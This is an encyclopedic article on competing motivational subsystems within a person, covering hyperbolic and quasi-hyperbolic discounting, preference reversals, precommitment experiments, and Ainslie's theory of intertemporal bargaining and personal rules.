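# Competing motivational subsystems and bargaining among internal interests

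## What it means for a mind to have competing interests

A mind has competing interests when its behaviour comes from several parts, called subsystems, that push toward different outcomes. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and biologists have each proposed versions of this idea, mostly to explain why people make plans and then break them, condemn what they are doing while they do it, and sometimes pay to take an option away from themselves. Subsystems with different goals form a coalition when they produce behaviour jointly, by competing, compromising or reaching some kind of agreement. Most of economics instead describes people as unified maximizers, agents with one fixed scale of value that accounts for all their choices.

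A smoker throws away his pack at eleven on Monday night, meaning to quit, and buys another at eight on Tuesday morning. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1980) described a man who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal in disgust and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. Such reversals could come from two competing parties within one person, but a unified maximizer can also behave erratically. We need a few definitions to see which kinds of erratic behavior it can produce.

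### Utility, and what choices reveal

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent can compare any two of them and the comparisons are transitive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). Transitivity means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the agent also ranks A at least as high as C.

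Those numbers show only the order of preference. To measure how much better one outcome is than another, decision theorists use lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A unified maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, using the same utility function every time.

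Economists can't observe utility functions directly, so they infer them from people's choices, an approach called revealed preference. If a shopper takes X when Y was also on the shelf, they conclude that she ranks X at least as high as Y. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that an agent's choices may fit the theory perfectly even when her actual beliefs and desires are quite different from the ones it assigns her. They add that the best explanation of a good fit is still usually that the theory describes something real.

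A single utility function governing both the night and the morning could still explain why the smoker bins his cigarettes on Monday night and buys a new pack on Tuesday morning. He might learn overnight that a chest scan came back clear, or learn by eight that the craving is worse than he expected. But a single function cannot rank the same thing in two ways, and Tuesday morning's cigarette is the same cigarette whether he is thinking about it on Monday or on Tuesday. A unified maximizer who knew on Monday exactly how Tuesday would feel, and knew that he would go out and buy a new pack, would keep the old one, since binning it would only cost him the price of a replacement. The standard theory therefore has trouble explaining a man who has done this forty times and still bins the pack, hoping to make Tuesday's cigarette harder to get.

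### Choices that no fixed utility function fits

Cyclic preferences are the clearest case of preferences that no utility function can represent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need a function with u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a stamp collector with preferences like these who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer. A coalition can easily have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. If one subsystem ranks the stamps A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, and the majority decides each pair, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

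Preference reversals are more common, and harder to establish. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow and yet prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. He can hold both preferences today without contradicting himself, but he does contradict himself if he takes the single apple on day 50 when nothing but the date has changed. This violates time consistency, the requirement that the plan he judges best today still look best when the time comes. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, describe an experiment in which Marco Casari offered people $100 after one delay or $110 after a longer one. Sixty-five percent chose the $100 when it was close but switched to the $110 when both payments were pushed further off.

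That shows a change of mind only if we assume that people who wait will answer as they now answer about short delays. Even when experimenters do wait and ask again, people may have learned something in between. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, worked out how much a revised choice can prove in that case. It proves very little when preferences have a single peak (one favourite option, and less liking the further an option lies from it). The data rule out a time-consistent agent only when the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier ranking, and researchers rarely see this. The evidence improves if people can put a price on each alternative. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, followed people's plans over several dates and found many reversals, but also a demand for flexibility,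 which is the opposite of what someone resisting temptation should want.

Many economists treat paying to remove an option as the real sign of inner conflict. A unified maximizer values a menu at the utility of the best item on it, so adding an item can never lower the menu's value. An agent who strictly prefers the menu {salad} to the menu {salad, cake} is therefore not a unified maximizer over food. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) defines a preference for commitment in this way, as strictly preferring part of a set of options to the whole set.

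Some people do have such a preference. Casari offered the subjects who had reversed themselves a chance to lock in the larger payment ahead of time, and 61.5 percent accepted when it was free, while 17.9 percent accepted when it cost two dollars. The smaller figure is better evidence of the preference, because a person who expected to wait for the $110 anyway would be indifferent to a free lock and might accept it.

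*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered smokers an account that paid no interest. Clients deposited their own money for six months, with no withdrawals, and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Since clients could at best break even, standard theory predicts that nobody would want the account. Eleven percent of the smokers who were offered it signed up, and they deposited 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Two thirds of them failed the test. Even so, on a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake, smokers who had been offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who had not.

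Giving up options is evidence of competing interests within a person only when nobody else's behaviour is at stake. As Giné and colleagues note, a locked savings account can protect money from a spouse or a cousin as well as from its owner. A more serious problem comes from a gym study, *Who Chooses Commitment?*, in which Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts that bound them to exercise more and contracts that bound them to exercise less. About half of those who took the first kind also took the second, and willingness to sign had little to do with any measure of time inconsistency. A single struggle for self-control does not easily explain both choices. Some of the demand for commitment is probably confusion, or a habit of saying yes to offers.

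### Moods and mixed feelings

In his lectures *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) distinguishes changing wants from conflicting ones. After breakfast a person has no appetite for dinner, but he can sensibly say what he would like tonight because he wants this evening's preferences to govern this evening. Similarly, a man who expects to enjoy the late film books a hotel room with a television. A man with conflicting wants also expects to want the film, but for that reason he asks for a room without a television so that he can't act on the desire. Schelling adds that he would pay extra to have the set disconnected.

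Ordinarily, on this account, a kind of referee allots time and money fairly among a person's passing moods. In the other case there is no referee, though not everyone accepts that this case exists. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and income, can explain addiction and habit. Schelling remarks that, in this formulation, they simply deny the phenomenon.

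Mixed feelings are even weaker evidence of competing interests. A smoker may love the taste, dread the disease and agonise over every cigarette, yet choose exactly as he would if he had a single utility function with a term for each. The economist Yuengert describes the standard view that it makes no difference whether reason or passion controls choice, provided the same one always does. Ambivalence counts as evidence only when it affects choice. For example, a dieter who always orders the salad but would pay to eat somewhere that serves no cake has shown that resisting the cake is a burden to her.

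### Three things that writers call inner parties

If the smoker really is a coalition, its members could be of different kinds. Much of the literature on divided minds is confusing because writers switch between these kinds.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie calls the competing parties interests, each of which is the set of reward-seeking processes that a particular kind of reward has selected and maintains. Interests take turns being dominant because, he argues, the pull of a reward rises steeply as it comes close. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, Ainslie (2003) describes the result as a state of limited warfare among successive motivational states, limited because today's self and tomorrow's share some goals. These parties cannot confront each other directly because they are in control at different times. Schelling recalls that as a boy, full of Antarctic exploration, he resolved to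 toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made the decision each evening when he was warm, cursed it each night when he was cold, and was warm again by the next bedtime, when he made the same decision.

Evolutionary psychologists more often mean modules, which are specialised mechanisms that each have their own inputs and function, and limited access to the information the others hold. Because modules all run at once, they can explain a kind of conflict that is hard to explain with interests. In a review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Scott-Kakures considers the novelist John Cheever, whose journals record both his disgust at his drinking and his reaching for the whiskey every noon. If a craving for drink simply takes over at noon, Cheever's preferences have switched, and that explains why he breaks his plan. Philosophers, though, have usually worried about the stranger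 case of someone who judges that he ought not to drink even as he reaches for the bottle. Scott-Kakures doubts that a theory of preferences switching over time addresses this case at all. A modular theory can explain it more easily, since one mechanism can produce the judgment while another moves the hand.

Biologists use the term "intragenomic conflict" for another kind of conflict, in which different behaviours of a body would best spread different genes within it. For example, a gene that a young mammal inherited from its father may spread best if the infant takes more milk than is best for the spread of a gene from its mother. Genes don't have desires, and such a conflict can exist without anyone feeling torn. The smoker's trouble is not by itself a reason to suspect one.

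A mechanism's evolutionary function can differ from its proximate goal. Its function is the effect that led natural selection to keep it, while its proximate goal is the outcome toward which it now pushes behaviour. A taste for sugar spread because it led our ancestors to ripe fruit, but today it also leads people to fizzy drinks. Smoking never helped our ancestors leave more children, yet a smoker's reward system pushes him toward nicotine as hard as toward anything else. Two mechanisms can also conflict even when they share a function. Hunger and fear both helped animals survive and breed, but they pull a grazing deer in opposite directions when there is a wolf near the good grass. A claim about what a subsystem pursues therefore needs evidence from behaviour, and an account of the subsystem's origins can't replace that evidence.

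Beliefs can conflict, just as goals can. The smoker may think on Monday night that cigarettes will kill him, and on Tuesday morning that one more pack makes no difference. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by values, so a shift in either can change his choice, and an observer who sees only the choice can't tell which one shifted. We can separate them by giving him the same facts at both times. If the disagreement disappears, it was about beliefs. If he still buys the pack with the mortality figures fresh in his mind, it was probably about goals.

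### From Plato's chariot to the society of mind

In the *Phaedrus*, Plato compares the soul to a charioteer with two horses, one obedient and one unruly. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that reason alone moves nobody to act, so only another passion can oppose a passion. Freud set the demand for immediate pleasure against a reality principle, but Ainslie points out that Freud thought this principle protects pleasure rather than replacing it. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) divided the mind into many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. Scott-Kakures reports Ainslie's objection that Plato's battle between reason and appetite does not explain why one of them wins on a given day. The theories that followed Schelling and Ainslie try to explain this by treating the parts of the mind as parties that bargain, bind one another or bid for control.

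### Coalition or unified maximizer

Describing people as coalitions is compatible with describing them as unified maximizers, because the first describes how their choices are produced and the second describes the pattern those choices form. A person whose subsystems had settled on a fixed rate of exchange among their goals, and kept to it, would pass every behavioural test of unity. Inconsistent choices don't prove that a person has competing subsystems either, since the person may just be tired or careless. Schelling says only that people act "as if" two selves alternated in command, and declines to say whether there really are two.

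A reversal is therefore the strongest evidence of competing interests when the person saw it coming and learned nothing in between. Paying to remove an option counts as evidence when nobody else is affected and the same person would not also pay for the opposite restriction. Bargaining can also be tested for directly. Suppose the smoker has settled into a rule of one cigarette after dinner, and then an all-night tobacconist opens downstairs, so that if the rule collapsed he would smoke two packs a day instead of one. A unified maximizer who was never going to break the rule has no reason to revise it, because an option he would not choose does not affect which option is best. If the rule is a truce between competing interests, its terms depend on what each would get without it, so they may well shift.

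## How discounting of delayed rewards creates rival interests

People value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which is called discounting. Ainslie derives his rival interests from how value falls with delay. If it falls by the same proportion with each unit of delay, a person's ranking of two rewards stays the same as they approach. Under any other pattern, some pairs switch order, so the person prefers each reward for a time.

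### Exponential and hyperbolic curves

In the economists' standard model, each day of waiting removes the same fraction of whatever value is left. A reward of amount A after a delay of D days has the present value

V = A × δ^D

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a reward of 100 units is worth 90 when it is a day away and 81 when it is two days away. This is exponential discounting. As Ainslie (1975) recounts in *Specious Reward*, the economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1956 that people's real curve falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones, and that they therefore change their preferences without learning anything new. Strotz gave no formula. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, uses one that grew out of experiments on how animals divide their effort between sources of food:

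V = A / (1 + kD)

Here k measures impatience, and the curve is called hyperbolic.

Suppose a person can have 50 units on a certain day (the smaller-sooner reward) or 100 units five days after that (the larger-later reward). The table gives the present value of each as the first date approaches, for a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day and an exponential discounter with δ = 0.9.

| Days until the 50 | Hyperbolic value of 50 | Hyperbolic value of 100 | Exponential value of 50 | Exponential value of 100 |
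|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.25 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 32.8 | 38.7 |
| 0 | 50 | 16.7 | 50 | 59.0 |

The hyperbolic discounter at first plans to wait for the 100, is indifferent when the 50 is four days away, and prefers the 50 once it is closer than that. The exponential discounter never changes his mind, because for him the later reward is always worth 2 × δ^5 times as much as the sooner one, however many days remain until the first reward. He can still be very impatient. If δ is 0.8, the ratio is 0.66 and he takes the 50, but he planned to take it from the start.

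Only exponential discounting ensures that preferences between delayed rewards never reverse as time passes. For that to hold, an extra day's wait must reduce a reward's value by the same proportion whether it begins today or next year, and multiplying by the same factor each day gives δ^D. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) calls this requirement stationarity. Hyperbolic discounting violates it. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that with k = 1, the first day of waiting halves a reward's value, while the tenth reduces what remains by one eleventh.

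A hyperbolic discounter's preferences reverse over time for only some pairs of rewards. With the same k and the same five-day gap, his preference between 50 units and a later reward reverses only if the later reward is between 50 and 300. If it is above 300, he waits even when the 50 is available immediately.

### How one curve produces several parties

Ainslie explains how one person with one way of valuing things can develop rival interests by asking which behaviours earn reward at which times. When the 50 is more than four days away, the person gains most by securing the 100, so he learns whatever helps him do that, such as handing his wallet to his wife before they go shopping. Within four days of the 50, he gains most by getting the 50, so he learns whatever helps with that instead, including excuses. After many rounds he has two sets of habits and plans, each maintained by its own reward,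 and these are the rival interests.

*The Elementary Interaction of Interests* (2001), a chapter of *Breakdown of Will*, compares interests to roommates who all want the use of one room. An interest has to be the highest bidder at some time, or it goes unrewarded and dies out, but being the highest bidder for a while isn't enough. The interest in the 100 wins easily at ten days but gets nothing if the person switches to the 50 at three days. It survives only if it can hold off its competitor until the larger reward arrives, so lasting interests tend to have learned to obstruct others. At ten days, the hyperbolic discounter in the table would give as much as 1.7 units to have the 50 removed as an option, while the exponential discounter would never give anything.

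Short-range interests learn to get around these obstacles. Scott-Kakures imagines a smoker who tells everyone he knows that he is quitting, so that a lapse would humiliate him. The smoker then finds himself taking long solitary drives in the country, where no one would see him smoke. Interests also differ in how long they dominate. In Ainslie's scheme, a compulsion such as miserliness can dominate for years and an addiction for hours or days, while an itch holds attention so briefly that scratching hardly feels like a choice.

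A single reward-seeking process is enough to produce competing interests if it discounts delayed rewards along a sufficiently bowed curve, so they don't require separate organs in the brain. Scott-Kakures wonders whether the curve explains weakness of will or merely represents it. That doubt would be hard to answer if the curve only redescribed the fact that people change their minds, but it also predicts that a creature will sometimes act against its own later choice, which experimenters can look for.

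### Reversals and precommitment in experiments

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. Pecking the green key brought two seconds at a food hopper, while pecking the white key brought four seconds of food, but four seconds later. Every trial lasted a minute, so taking the quick food did not make the next trial come sooner. The experimenters then added the same extra delay to both options, starting at a hundredth of a second and going up to 12 seconds. With almost no extra delay, all six birds chose the smaller meal. All six switched to the larger one before the extra delay reached eight seconds. When the experimenters reduced the extra delay to almost nothing again, four birds returned to the smaller meal and two kept choosing the larger one. A discount curve alone doesn't explain those two birds,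 which may have formed a habit during the eleven-month experiment.

People show the same pattern over much longer delays. Scott-Kakures quotes Ainslie as saying that when he asks rooms full of people to choose between a cheque for $100 now and one for $200 in three years, more than half usually take the $100. When the choice is between $100 in six years and $200 in nine, nearly everyone picks the $200. Researchers have also asked people what immediate sum they would accept in place of a later one, at many delays, and a hyperbola fits the answers better than an exponential curve. Ainslie reports that this holds even in auctions designed to stop people from misstating their price.

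These experiments show that rankings depend on delay, but not that the chooser does anything about it, so the precommitment experiments matter more for the theory of interests. Ainslie found in 1974 that some pigeons would peck a key whose only effect was to prevent them from later being offered a small immediate meal. Another team tested precommitment with electric shocks instead of food. Animals tend to put off a small shock even when that means getting a larger one later, but when they could press a lever well in advance, they committed themselves to the small shock.

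Shoppers buy tempting foods in small packets even though large ones are cheaper, and students set deadlines for their own term papers. Such behaviour can be explained in other ways, since a shopper may be short of cash or cupboard space. People may also commit themselves out of confusion or politeness, as some probably did in the gym study by Carrera and colleagues, but politeness is unlikely to explain why pigeons peck a key.

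### Present bias and visceral arousal

Most behavioural economists use a different formula, which David Laibson adapted in the 1990s from a model of how generations share wealth. In quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting, an immediate reward keeps its full value, and any delayed reward is worth

V = A × β × δ^D

where β is a number below 1 that penalises a reward for not being available now. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 0.99. In the earlier example, the 100 is worth 47.5 when the 50 is immediate, so the person takes the 50. If both rewards lie in the future, β multiplies each of them and cancels out, and he prefers the 100. This gives a reversal, as *It will be worth it, in the end* (2026) shows for both formulas, but the timing is different. A beta-delta discounter sticks to his plan until the 50 is actually available, whereas the hyperbolic discounter has already abandoned his with four days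 to go.

George Loewenstein proposed that this last-minute jump in value occurs because the nearness of some rewards arouses hunger, craving or another visceral state, which makes a person much less patient. Later brain-imaging studies seemed to find separate brain areas for patient and impatient valuation. If this is right, the smoker's short-range interest is a distinct system that switches on when he smells tobacco, rather than a phase of the same process that made him throw the pack away.

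Ainslie's best evidence against attributing impulsive choices to arousal is that preferences reverse even when both rewards are too distant to arouse anyone. Some people chose $50 in one year over $100 in three, but many of them switched when both payments were delayed by three more years. Beta-delta discounting predicts no such reversal, because both rewards are in the future in both questions. Ainslie also points to impulses that involve little arousal, like procrastination, and to ones that outlast it, like buying a house against one's better judgment or never starting a pension. Even when arousal is present, it may follow the decision to give in. A dieter who finds a loophole in her resolution may start to crave cake because she has just given herself permission to eat it.

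Ainslie's remaining objection concerns δ. The beta-delta model assumes that people are patient by nature and become impatient when aroused. Ainslie thinks that we are born with steep curves and have to learn a banker's patience. Adults still show these steep curves when they choose relief from an unpleasant noise. He argues that people can learn patience because hyperbolic curves stay relatively high at long delays, so distant rewards add up when a person chooses for a whole series at once, which he calls bundling.

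Ainslie accepts that arousal matters. Other researchers have found that people in an emotional state choose smaller, sooner rewards more often, and he concedes that a sudden craving, when the reward is no closer than before, is a problem for a purely hyperbolic discount curve too. Arousal may well explain why the smell of bread leads people to buy it, but it is much less able to explain why people don't save for retirement.

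### Delay as a risk

Ainslie (2021), in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, noted no apparent disagreement among 26 commentators about the hyperbolic discount curve, though some thought other models could yield the same predictions. One of these models treats delay as risk, and under it there would be no rival interests.

A delayed reward may never arrive. If the daily chance of losing it is constant and known, a person should discount exponentially. Usually he doesn't know the chance and has to average over the possibilities. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that for one natural distribution of possible risks, this average is exactly 1/(1 + kD). The hyperbolic discounter in the table could therefore be a unified maximizer who is unsure how safe it is to wait.

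Such a person would not go back on his plan. If both rewards are still on offer after ten days, that is evidence that the risk is low, and with k = 1 the chance that the 100 will still be available in another five days is now 11/16. The 100 is therefore worth about 69 units to him, more than the 50 he could take now, so he waits as he intended. If a stranger offered him the same choice today, he would take the 50, because he would have no such evidence. Answers from a single session that fit a bowed discount curve therefore don't prove that someone has competing interests. Precommitment is much better evidence, because a person like this would have no use for it.

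Risk may still explain why animals evolved to discount steeply, even though natural selection would seem to work against hyperbolic discounting. The person in the table would give up as much as 1.7 units at ten days to swap the 50 for the 100, and as much as 33 units at the last moment to swap back. Ainslie notes in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing* that a competitor could exploit this by trading with such a person repeatedly. But waiting is often dangerous in the wild. A small animal hiding from a predator burns energy it may not be able to replace. It may therefore do well to weigh that danger against the predator and leave cover sooner in winter than in summer, even though this looks impatient.

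Uncertainty about delayed food doesn't explain the pigeons' choices in Ainslie and Herrnstein's experiment. Food followed their pecks reliably for 320 sessions, and at the shortest delays most of them still chose the food that came sooner. They may have inherited a rule of thumb that suited riskier surroundings. That would explain the origin of their steep discount curve, but they would still have the curve and the conflicts it creates.

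### Mistakes that look like impatience

People may not calculate discounted values. *Comparing Incommensurable Quantities* describes a simpler procedure, in which they compare one wait with the other and one sum with the other. If the two waits seem about the same, they ignore them and take the larger sum. This is enough to produce the reversal with the cheques, because nine years seems a lot like six, but three years doesn't seem much like now. Choices alone often can't show whether people are using this procedure or discounting. Response times might help, and *A large-scale dataset of choice and response-time data in intertemporal choice* (Pongratz and Schoemann, 2026) provides them for nearly 1.2 million choices by 11,852 people.

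Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) report a more damaging result in *Complexity and Time*. They asked people to value sums such as $50 in 12 months, and also "$50 shrunk 12 times", by four percent each time, and paid immediately. The second task involves no waiting, so impatience can't affect the answer, and anyone who doesn't discount exponentially loses money. People still gave hyperbolic answers. They marked the payment down too much for the first few steps and too little for the later ones, and the pattern was 86 percent as strong as with real delays. In a separate experiment about delays, the pattern almost vanished in choices that people felt sure of and repeated when asked again.

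This badly weakens the evidence from curve fitting, at least for money, because people who find the arithmetic hard will produce a hyperbola whatever their preferences are. It weakens the evidence from reversals less. Enke and colleagues found that the confusion did not distort estimates of present bias from questions that delay both payments equally. The pigeon experiment also delayed both rewards equally, and it required no arithmetic.

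### Asking the same people twice

According to the theory of interests, people's preferences shift toward the sooner reward as it gets close. To test this, Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, had students choose between $100 and a slightly different sum a week later. They answered for payments starting that day and for payments starting four weeks later, and he asked them again after the four weeks had passed. Of 117 students, 48 percent gave the same answer both times, or 60 percent if answers within a dollar of each other count as the same.

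The other students changed their answers, but often not as a hyperbolic curve predicts. Of the 61 who changed, 37 had become less patient, a majority that could be due to chance. Twenty-five of the 61 had shown no sign of a bowed curve in the first session. Cash shortages may account for some of the rest, because 18 of the 37 who became less patient had at some point taken the immediate $100 on every question, as a student who badly needed money would.

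A long-running study of Danish adults supports the same conclusion. *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* (2025) could not reject exponential discounting for the population as a whole, but it rejected the hypotheses that people's discounting is stable over time and that their choices are consistent. If someone's patience simply drifts, he can't predict which way his preferences will move, so he has no lasting pair of opposed interests and little reason to restrict his future choices.

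Money is a poor stand-in for whiskey, though, because people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. Their estimate for unpleasant work fell between the two. Someone with a β of 0.938 and no other impatience would take $50 today over a later payment only if the later payment was below about $53. With a β of 0.750, he would take a treat today over a later one up to a third better. The size of the gap is uncertain. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a thesis that covers 1,050 estimates of β, found that they depend heavily on method, and that experimenters who make both payments equally easy to collect tend to find less present bias. Halevy similarly objects that, in a well-known experiment where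 people revised their plans for tedious work but not for money, they made the plans in a laboratory and the revisions online. Even so, the evidence for a strong pull toward immediate rewards is clearly better for things people consume than for cash, and Ainslie set out to explain drinking and smoking.

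## Bargaining between present and future selves

A hyperbolic discounter who foresees a temptation can sometimes arrange to remove it, but people also resist temptations that are immediately available. Ainslie attributes this to intertemporal bargaining, in which a person's present and expected future selves reach something like an agreement even though they never exist at the same time. He calls the study of such bargains picoeconomics because it concerns an economy within a single person.

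Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, compares willpower to the tactics of a legislator whose measure is about to lose a vote. The legislator can hold the floor and ignore opponents who want to speak, or attach the measure to a bigger bill that most members want. Holding the floor corresponds to what Ainslie calls suppression, in which a dieter keeps his eyes and thoughts off a slice of cake. Ainslie thinks this works only for a while because the dieter will sooner or later look again. Attaching the measure to a bigger bill corresponds to what he calls resolve, in which the dieter treats the choice about this slice as a choice about his whole diet.

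### Choosing for a whole series

Treating many choices as one can change which option a hyperbolic discounter prefers. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) gives the example of a person with a discount rate (k) of 0.003 per day who chooses between $500 now and $1,000 in a year. The $1,000 has a present value of 1,000 / (1 + 0.003 × 365), or $477, so he takes the $500. If a single choice instead settles three payments, he can have $500 now and again after one and two years, or $1,000 after one, two and three years. The table gives the present value of each payment.

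| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three payments of $500 | 500.0 | 238.7 | 156.7 | | 895.4 |
| Three payments of $1,000 | | 477.3 | 313.5 | 233.4 | 1,024.2 |

He now prefers the larger payments, though his k is the same. Waiting costs him $23 on the first pair, but it gains him $75 on the second and $77 on the third. The curve flattens as delays grow, so an extra year matters less when both payments are far off.

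Bundling choices in this way doesn't change an exponential discounter's preference. Suppose he also values $1,000 in a year at $477, so that each year of waiting multiplies a reward's value by 0.477. Three payments of $1,000 are then worth $814 to him, and three of $500 are worth $853. The larger payments are worth 95.5 percent as much as the smaller ones, just as in the single pair. This ratio holds for a series of any length, because each added year of delay reduces both values in a pair by the same factor.

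Ainslie argues that bundling also counts against the beta-delta formula, but whether it does depends on the values of β and δ. With β at 0.5 and δ at 0.99 per year, a person takes $500 now over $1,000 in a year, because the later payment is worth only $495 to him now. But he prefers three yearly payments of $1,000 starting in a year, worth $1,470, to three of $500 starting now, worth $993. Ainslie accepts that such cases exist, but they require assuming the long-run patience that he wants to explain.

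### Staking the series on one choice

Outside a laboratory, the person doesn't have to choose for all three years at once. He can plan to take the $500 today and wait for the $1,000 on the two later occasions, and this plan is worth $1,047 to him, more than waiting every time. A year later he will have the same reason to make another exception. In a 1999 model of this problem by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, people who don't foresee their own reversals never finish their long-term plans, while those who do can only look for plans that their later selves will follow. Foreseeing a temptation doesn't make them any better at resisting it.

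Ainslie replies that the person may not believe his own promise to reform. He has broken such promises before, and he doesn't know how he will choose next year. His best evidence of this is what he does today. If he takes the $500, he will expect to take it next time, and if he waits, he can be more confident of waiting again. He therefore has more at stake today than the two payments in front of him. Recursive self-prediction is the process of treating one's present choice as evidence of one's future choices and letting that change the present choice.

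In the table, waiting today costs $23, and waiting on both later occasions, rather than on neither, is worth $151 at today's values. If he expects to act the same way both times later, waiting today is worthwhile when it raises his chance of waiting later by more than about 15 percentage points. If he is certain that he will give in later, or certain that he won't, today's choice is no evidence of what he will do, and he should take the $500.

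His estimate of that chance also affects what he does, which in turn affects the estimate. *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (Ainslie, 2009) describes a dieter who meets a tempting food and guesses that she will resist it. Her guess makes the diet look more likely to succeed, so she has more to lose by eating. Then she notices a plausible excuse. The possibility that she will use it and later decide that she lapsed lowers her expectations so far that a small consideration could determine whether she eats. Ainslie concludes that nobody, including the dieter, can predict her choice from her incentives alone. That may be true to experience, but it also means that a single choice can hardly be evidence against the theory.

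### A prisoner's dilemma without retaliation

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who meet repeatedly may cooperate because each can punish the other's defection in the next round. Ainslie thinks a person's successive selves are in a similar position. In the example above, today's self does best if he takes the $500 and the later selves wait, but he would rather every self waited than none did.

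The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that this is not a true prisoner's dilemma, because people have no motive to retaliate against their past selves. A man who got drunk on Tuesday to punish himself for getting drunk on Monday would only harm himself again. Ainslie agrees, but thinks that lost confidence has the same effect as retaliation. If a recovering alcoholic drinks on Monday, he has reason on Tuesday to think that he has already lost his sobriety and would gain nothing by refusing a drink. Foreseeing this on Monday deters him from drinking, much as a threat of retaliation would.

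Ainslie illustrated the logic of bargaining between present and future selves with a game in which people in a room took turns choosing between a dollar for themselves and ten cents for everyone. With thirty players, each would end up with three dollars if all chose the ten cents and one dollar if none did. But choosing the ten cents costs a player ninety cents, so it pays only if his example leads more than nine later players to do the same. As Ainslie points out, the players were separate people rather than one person at different times. The game illustrates the incentives but doesn't show that a single person faces them in dealing with his future selves.

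Lost confidence also differs from an opponent's retaliation in that it depends on what a person thinks he did, rather than on what he actually did. He can therefore save the agreement after a lapse by not noticing the lapse or by deciding that it didn't count. Ainslie uses this to explain why people so often hide their lapses from themselves.

### Personal rules and their loopholes

A person can treat one choice as evidence about others only if he has some idea of which choices belong together. Ainslie calls the principles that group them "personal rules". Some are explicit, like a resolution not to drink before six. Others are just a sense that "if I skip my run today, I'll skip it tomorrow". A person may also experience a rule as loyalty to a dead parent or as a fact about his character.

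People tempted to break a personal rule look for a reason why it does not apply to the present case. An alcoholic may argue that drinking on New Year's Eve does not mean he will drink during the rest of the year. He is probably right, but he could argue the same about his birthday, then his friends' birthdays, and then Saturdays. A bright line, such as the one between some alcohol and none, is a boundary that leaves no room for such arguments. Alcoholics Anonymous tells its members to admit that they are helpless against drink. Ainslie reads this as advice to stop negotiating exceptions, so that every drink puts a member's entire sobriety at stake.

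Dieters can't draw a clear line at total abstinence, as smokers and alcoholics can, because they have to eat something. Ainslie cites older studies in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only five percent of overweight dieters kept the weight off. The contrast fits his theory but is weak evidence for it. A smoker's craving fades as he abstains, while a dieter tends to get hungrier as he loses weight, so dieting might be harder even with a perfect rule.

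People can also use one good rule as an excuse to break another. In a commentary on Ainslie's article, Mayer and Freund imagine a student who has planned an afternoon in the library but goes to help in a community garden instead. The weather is lovely, and she can excuse skipping the library because she has kept her rule about doing good works.

The theory also predicts how outside events should change the terms of a rule. If an all-night tobacconist opens below the home of a smoker who allows himself one cigarette after dinner, the smoker has more at stake each evening and so more reason to keep strictly to his rule. The shop may also make a second cigarette more tempting.

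Successful bargaining can make a person look like a unified maximizer. Ainslie suggests that people in competitive markets learn a rule of discounting money exponentially, and can keep to it as long as the rate isn't so low that they are constantly tempted to break it. Tests would show that such a person's choices about money are consistent over time, but might not show the same for choices about whiskey.

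### The costs of rules

Relying on precedent makes a single lapse more damaging. Researchers who study relapse in drinkers, smokers and dieters describe an "abstinence violation effect", in which someone who gives in after a period of success suddenly loses faith in his ability to resist the next temptation. A dieter who has eaten one biscuit may finish the packet because he thinks the diet is already over. Confidence takes much longer to build than to lose. The Victorian psychologist Alexander Bain warned that giving in once undoes the effect of resisting many times.

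After failing several times in the same situation, a person may give up in that situation to protect his resolve in others. A smoker decides that he has to smoke after meals. A student who has lost her nerve a few times concludes that she can't speak in class, because another failed attempt might cast doubt on her courage everywhere else. Ainslie thinks this is why people often describe something they could in principle choose as a symptom they can't help.

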